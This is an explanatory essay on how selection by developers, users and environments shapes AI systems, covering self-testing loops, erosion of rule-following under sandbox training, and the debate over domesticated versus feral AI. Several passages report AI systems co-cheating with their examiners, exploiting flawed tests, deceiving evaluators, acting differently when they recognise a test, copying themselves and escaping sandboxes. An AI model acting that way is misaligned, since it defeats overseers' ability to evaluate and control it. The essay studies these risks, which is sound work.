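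In a further experiment, each new program had to compete against earlier champions. Over successive rounds, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had never faced. When the researchers kept ten past champions instead of one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. An operator who adds new test questions has the same reason to keep the old ones, because an agent that adapts to the new questions may lose abilities that the old ones required.

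### When the examiner also writes the answers

Language models can now write tests for other language models, including the expected answers. *Code-A1* (2026), for example, trains one model to write code and another to write tests that break it, and reports better results than training on fixed tests written by people. The test writer earns reward only for tests that are valid as well as hard. If the tests didn't have to be valid, it could earn reward with tests that correct code fails, like the ones in Vaid's experiments.

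Validity is harder to enforce when no program can check it. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a proposer writes questions and answers based on documents, and a solver learns from them. The proposer is rewarded most for questions that the solver only occasionally gets right. If the proposer writes a wrong answer, the solver learns the mistake and may repeat it on a later question from the same document, and the system then counts the match between their answers as success.

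A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, checked the answers against the documents without influencing the training. Over three rounds, the share of comparisons in which proposer and solver agreed on a wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.3% to 8.8% for one with 9 billion. The training signal also rose, so judged by that signal alone, the system seemed to be improving. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, but stress that the term does not imply intent.

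Asking the same model six more times before accepting a question barely helped, lowering the final shares of false agreement to 5.7% and 7.2%. The researchers got better results when they divided the documents into two groups and had questions from each group scored by a solver that had trained only on the other. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%, and average accuracy on seven outside benchmarks was more than 8 percentage points higher than with the original system. The two solvers can still share errors from their original training.

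Other self-testing systems show a similar decline. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the accuracy of one system's self-made answers fell from 83% to 65% in five rounds when it chose its questions freely. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that an earlier system stopped improving or got worse after about three rounds, while more varied questions led to gains for five. Variety may not be enough when the examiner is very capable. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that such an examiner can earn the maximum reward by setting problems that teach the solver nothing useful, and recommends basing the problems firmly on outside material.

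### When the task and the rules conflict

Even a sound test may cover only part of what an operator wants. A coding test, for example, checks whether a program runs but not whether the agent broke into another system to finish it. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what selection does when completing a task conflicts with following a rule of conduct. In one of their examples, an assistant must decide whether to share a document with someone who may have no right to see it.

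In their model, a lineage consists of many copies of one agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between completing the task and following the rule. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces the same number of new copies, and the others produce none.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in 20%. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the highest rate any strategy can reach. But if all copies do this, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average to arrive. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct. Its members succeed only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

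More generally, if the environment rewards the task with probability *p* and a share *f* of the copies chooses it, the growth a lineage loses per generation, compared with the best split, is

*p* × ln(*p* / *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*))

The unit is the nat, which belongs to the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Average success of a copy | Growth lost per generation, in nats |
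|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.04 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 80% | Unlimited, since the lineage dies out |

A loss of 0.14 nats per generation adds up quickly. Suppose selection rewards the task in eight of ten generations and conduct in the other two. The 80-20 lineage then grows in proportion to 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067, and the 95-5 lineage in proportion to 0.95⁸ × 0.05² = 0.0017, so the 95-5 lineage ends up about a quarter as large.

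This result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy served a different user, and the users judged independently, some copies would succeed in every generation whatever the lineage did, so always choosing the task would be best. If the risk is shared in only half of the generations, the best strategy is to choose the task 88% of the time. The result also depends on the size of the penalty. If copies that break the rule when the environment rewards conduct still leave a fifth as many copies as those that follow it, always choosing the task is best even when the risk is fully shared.

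A lineage can also match the rewards and still behave badly. In the 80-20 case, most copies break the rule even in generations that reward good conduct. The fastest-growing lineage completely gives up a forbidden action only in situations where the environment never rewards that action.

### How later training wears conduct away

Designers rarely know in advance how often people will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues therefore study a learner that keeps count. If it has met a situation *n* times, and the environment rewarded the task in *k* of them, the share of its copies that choose the task is

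(1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*)

They call the process socialization when people supply the rewards. With enough experience, the learner matches human judgements in every situation it keeps encountering.

Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and people always rewarded good conduct. About 1% of its copies still break the rule. The developer then trains it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is complete. Each encounter with the situation there shifts the count of rewards towards completing the task. After 100 such encounters, half of the copies break the rule. But an evaluator who watches one randomly chosen copy at each encounter will more likely than not see a violation within the first 12.

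More human experience delays the majority's change of sides much more than it delays the first violation. With 1,000 human encounters instead of 100, the majority changes sides after 1,000 sandbox encounters, ten times as many as before. The first violation is likely within 37 sandbox encounters, only about three times as many as before. It comes sooner in a large deployment. If 100 copies are observed after 100 human encounters, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks the rule the first time the situation comes up in the sandbox.

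A learner that forgets has less protection. If it moves its share a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse the majority, however long people have trained it. Forgetting also lets the learner follow human judgements as they change, but it will keep its good conduct only if it keeps returning to people who reward that conduct.

Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks that learned to predict which action would earn the reward. They trained the networks first on human rewards, with about 139 encounters per situation, and then in the sandbox. In situations where people never rewarded the task, networks that kept revisiting their whole history during training broke the rules 12% of the time after 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example did so more than 97%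 of the time after three or four encounters per situation.

Networks that revisit their history retain bad habits just as well as good ones. After starting with about 14 sandbox encounters per situation, these networks still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 139 human encounters. They had only two or three inputs, so the experiment gives little indication of how quickly a language model would change. Brennan and colleagues propose repeating it with one.

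### Learning a rule or building it in

A designer could instead give the agent fixed weights for the value of the task and the importance of the rule. If the task has any weight, the agent will break any rule once the task becomes valuable enough, even where people never reward violations. Evaluators could test real agents for this by holding the rule and the harm constant, raising the value of the task step by step, and checking whether violations become more frequent.

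No reward is large enough to make an agent break a fixed prohibition, and sandbox training cannot weaken it. But the prohibition also cannot adapt if the designer was wrong. The next table compares it with two learners over 139 encounters with one situation. The open-minded learner uses the formula above. The cautious learner starts as though it had already seen 10,000 cases in which people rewarded conduct and one in which they rewarded the task. The survival figures are for deployments of 100 copies.

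| | Open-minded learner | Cautious learner | Fixed prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is right: expected violations by one watched copy | 4.5 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Rule is right: survival if one violation ends the deployment | Under 0.01% | 25% | 100% |
| Rule is wrong 5% of the time: survival | 92% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the last row, people reward the forbidden action in 5% of encounters, and the deployment ends if none of the 100 copies takes the action when it would be rewarded. The cautious learner is then almost as fragile as the prohibition, because its copies rarely try the action.

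A prohibition therefore works better than learning when the designer is sure of the rule, especially when a single violation could end the deployment. When the designer is unsure, learning works better, unless a single violation could end the deployment, in which case no choice is safe under every possibility. Brennan and colleagues recommend deciding situation by situation, because an agent that refused every task would fail wherever people sometimes want the task done.

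The choice is less stark if selection penalises wrongful refusals less. Suppose copies that wrongly refuse a task still leave half as many copies as those that complete it. Always refusing is then best as long as people reward the task in at most half of cases. A learner can always refuse while its estimate of how often people reward the task stays below that threshold, and change its behaviour if the evidence pushes the estimate above it. Its first violation in a sandbox also comes much later, after a number of encounters proportional to its human experience. Operators can reduce the penalty by keeping agents that decline a task for a plausible reason. The model also leaves out the option of asking a person for clarification, which would often be better than completing or refusing the task.

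### What the environment teaches

The agents in this model learn whatever the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues warn that a badly designed or manipulated environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct. Their model assumes that the reward is accurate and that agents cannot influence it, so it excludes agents that deceive their evaluators. If the people giving the rewards approve of whatever looks responsible, the agents will learn to do what those people approve of, even when the approval is mistaken. The agents would then acquire beliefs that Eicher would call deceptive, and a long memory would help preserve them.

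Good conduct also has to benefit the lineage that shows it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion paper, distinguishes benefits that all AI lineages share from human responses that specifically reward aligned behaviour. Suppose one company's agents report security flaws in software that everyone uses. All agents then work in a safer environment, including those that never report anything. The reporting agents gain no advantage over the others unless customers or regulators favour them for it.

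## How much of the selection do designers control?

Customers and regulators can reward good conduct only if they can influence which agents continue. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about how much influence people have and how much it protects them.

### Natural selection or breeding?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks set off the current debate in 2023 with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many of them, they differ in how well they do, and people copy some of their features more than others. He expected companies and governments under competitive pressure to adopt the most effective agents and hand them more and more decisions, and predicted that such agents will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Natural selection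 sometimes produces altruism, for example among relatives or between animals that return favours, but Hendrycks doubts those circumstances will hold between people and far more capable AIs.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that his conclusion depends on who does the selecting, which Lewontin's conditions don't specify. Dog breeding meets all the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated as long as people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates.

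Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that feral AIs competing for computing power and money would be a grave danger. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AIs for lethality.

One objection is that an AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the objection is circular. This is a fair reply when the scheming is deliberate, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour that serves no selfish aim. In El and Zou's experiments, training models on an audience's choices usually made misleading content more common, although the models had nothing to gain from it.

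Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. Similarly, an operator who copies the most upvoted agents deliberately selects for votes and unconsciously selects for any traits that win votes, such as boldness.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites.

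Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders chose traits such as the taste of milk, which had no effect on whether people could control the animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the argument, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and greater ability makes it easier for AIs to deceive people and escape control. Partial control is also risky because a measure that stops most runaway AIs would leave the ones that can evade it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. The three researchers therefore want central and complete human control over AI reproduction.

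Boudry responded with a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses the longer essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. In the essay, Boudry argues that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Boudry also answers the objection that nobody is in charge when anyone can copy and modify an open model. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and Boudry expects a similar variety of AI breeders to make it less likely that all AIs evolve towards one selfish type.

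Neither argument is conclusive. Skill at finding security flaws would help an AI escape from a computer, but skill at chess would not. In terms of the Lande-Arnold equation, the two sides disagree about a covariance, namely whether the more capable versions among those a developer can choose from are also harder to control. Boudry cites an observation that newer models score better on alignment tests, but developers have worked on alignment as well as ability, so the trend does not isolate the effect of selecting for ability. The many breeders select for different traits only where their preferences differ, and nearly all of them want to pay less.

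Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledged that this ability did not evolve, but it makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible.

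In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the precautionary principle also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. Boudry also maintains that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That reason is wrong wherever approval decides which version continues, such as when a developer releases the variant that did best with Arena's voters.

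The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and finds it plausible that some will get loose anyway. They still disagree about what would happen then. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans.

The boundary between breeding and an ecosystem is also unclear. A reader's comment under Boudry's second essay cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Those agents escaped supervision for a time, but they would be feral in Boudry's sense only if they had also taken control of their own reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They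 propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, which would cover both the model and the whole system around it.

### What would count against each side?

Hendrycks grants that competition has made some technologies safer, including aviation. His prediction about AI would look wrong if deceptive and power-seeking systems kept becoming less common even as competition between companies increased.

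Boudry and Friederich's claim about selfishness would be weakened if successive versions of an AI became slightly more deceptive or harder to switch off while developers were trying to select against those traits. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. Harm from AIs that people select for engagement would not count as evidence against the claim, because Boudry blames the people, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive. Excluding such harm makes the claim easier to defend but less reassuring, since the harm is the same whoever is to blame.

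Müller and colleagues' argument would be weaker if many generations of selection for ability left AIs as easy to control as before, including in tests the AIs could not recognise as tests.

In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao (2026) reject a premise of much of this debate. The title implies that they agree with Hendrycks about the danger but not about its cause. Pilgrim and colleagues, who list the paper among the warnings about uncontrolled evolution, report a result that fits its thesis. The agents in their token market ended up cheap to run and nearly useless. This resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks described, but no agent was pursuing an interest of its own. If harm can arise this way, a breeder could not prevent it just by removing selfishness. The thesis would lose support if evolving populations did serious harm only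 after their members began to favour their own survival.

### When AIs design their successors

A dog breeder chooses among puppies that differ largely by chance, but an AI that writes its own successor decides what its designers can choose from. It may also decide how much effort to spend searching for improvements, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls agent-directed evolution.

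Harris represents this process as a branching tree in which no design recurs. A biological population, by contrast, can drift back to an earlier state because mutations in DNA are roughly reversible. People cannot control what an AI designs, but they control its fitness, which here means how much computing power they give its descendants. They therefore have the control over reproduction that Boudry and Friederich consider decisive.

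Even so, picking the best current version can be a mistake. Suppose version A leaves three successors, and each of its descendants leaves one. Version B leaves one successor, and each of its descendants leaves two. After three generations, A's line has three members and B's has four. B's line then doubles every generation, while A's stays at three. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. It is the geometric mean of the line's average fitness in each generation.

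If each AI designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness can fall to zero, because people have nothing better to select.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and at least a fixed share η of every AI's successors must be "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as their parent and only reproduce themselves. Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%. At least a tenth of the unlocked AIs' successors are locked, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation. Once an AI with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its locked copies outgrow the unlocked population, and only fitter locked lines can displace them.

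Average fitness can keep fluctuating even if every AI has a 10% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The guaranteed long-run growth factor is then only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking may not prevent large numbers of useless AIs from appearing repeatedly.

High fitness is good for people only if it goes with human benefit. When both conditions hold, and expected benefit depends continuously on fitness, average benefit settles at the level that accompanies maximum fitness, which may be low. The average is also the wrong measure if a single bad AI could cause a catastrophe, because a few bad designs can keep appearing even when almost all of the population is near maximum fitness.

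Harris's result on deception shows most clearly why control over reproduction may not be enough. Suppose an AI's fitness is the sum of what it earns through real capability and what it earns by deceiving its evaluators. If both parts have a limit and AIs pass them on independently, locking drives both to their maximum. A locked copy preserves a talent for deception as faithfully as any other. If the two parts were not independent, because deceiving people used up resources that an AI needed for real work, selection would favour whichever use earned more.

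Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, but agents could still gain by exploiting a flawed test, as most of the models in Vaid's experiments readily did. Harris's model also leaves out merged designs and strategic behaviour between lineages, so its theorems show what can happen under simple rules and are not a forecast.

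### Is breeding safe only if the breeder can see the trait?

Darwin wrote that "man can act only on external and visible characters", a line Boudry and Friederich quote. Müller and colleagues make this limit central to their case. They argue that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to evaluate them "phenotypically", by what they do rather than how they work inside, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

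Suppose a version of an agent fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If users then give the released version a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Running more tests doesn't solve the problem if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

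Boudry replies that breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This is a good answer to the claim that opacity makes selection blind, because a developer can select against rudeness without understanding which weights cause it. The reply is weaker on rare failures. Breeders sometimes got nasty surprises, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. But a company can give millions of people a new model in a day, whereas a bad potato variety takes seasons to spread.

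Designers can select against a trait they cannot observe if it is correlated with one they can. For example, if agents that admit small mistakes are also less likely to conceal large ones, rewarding the admissions will reduce the concealment. But selection may weaken that correlation. Even when designers can observe a harmful trait, they have little reason to remove it if the harm falls on someone else.

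### Who selects, who sees and who pays?

Different people control the copying of an AI system's weights, prompts, skills and posts, although people often discuss the system as one thing that reproduces under one kind of control. The table shows four common cases.

| Selection point | Who sets the signal | Who sees the result | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer chooses a model version | The developer, often using tests and users' votes | The developer before release, users afterwards | Users and third parties, and the developer if customers leave |
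| A firm copies a prompt | Managers who track costs, speed or sales | The firm, as far as it checks the work or hears complaints | Mostly the firm's customers |
| A user switches assistants | The user, influenced by price and rankings | The user, but only in their own conversations | The user and anyone else the assistant affects |
| An agent copies another agent | Whoever wrote the acceptance test or ranking rule | Possibly nobody | The operator and whoever relies on the work |

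Developers come closest to the dog breeder. They can run tests, read transcripts and retrain a model that misbehaves, which Boudry regards as domestication. But they also have to sell the model. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* points out that each purchase helps pay for the next version, so buyers select for usefulness and also for sycophancy. The post describes these pressures as fairly benign and military demand as more worrying, because military buyers prize obedience and an obedient model will also follow an evil or mistaken order. It offers no data for this opinion and gives little weight to the possibility that buyers cannot tell a useful answer from a pleasing one.

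A firm that copies prompts may see the savings more clearly than the damage. Suppose a shorter prompt saves the firm 2 cents per answer but causes one extra mistake in every 1,000 answers, and each mistake costs a customer $100. Customers lose an average of 10 cents per answer. If the firm compensates only one affected customer in ten, it pays an average of 1 cent per answer and still gains 1 cent, so the prompt spreads even though customers lose five times what it saves.

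Users who switch assistants know whether they liked the answers, but they see only a small sample of what an assistant does, and some of the harm it causes falls outside their conversations. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users copied whichever assistants had served their owners best, and in large groups this left nearly everyone worse off.

Designers have the least direct control when agents copy one another. In Vaid's teams, the label "accepted" encouraged agents to imitate a cheat, although the instructions forbade cheating. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the related point that selection can happen at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, and a platform that uses it may then select for engagement or skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that people still choose at each stage, which is true, but the platform's choice can undo the company's, and perhaps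 neither is watching which habits spread among the agents.

### When do people notice poor work?

Customers abandon products that fail, and developers fix them. Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show how well this can work. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety, investigators examine accidents and regulators set standards. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In the table's terms, the public saw the result, knew which company was responsible and could penalize it.

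Some uses of AI meet the same conditions. A programmer whose coding assistant writes programs that crash finds out within minutes, suffers the consequences and can switch assistants the same day. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work, but note that in other fields people can't or don't verify it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge another difference from aviation and nuclear power. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for regulators to identify them all in advance.

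The hardest cases are those in which the harm appears late and falls on someone who did not choose the agent. Suppose a hospital picks the agent that summarises medical research fastest, and that agent gives too much weight to a weak study. A patient who receives the wrong treatment as a result may never learn that an agent was involved, and the hospital's figures will show only that the summaries arrived on time.
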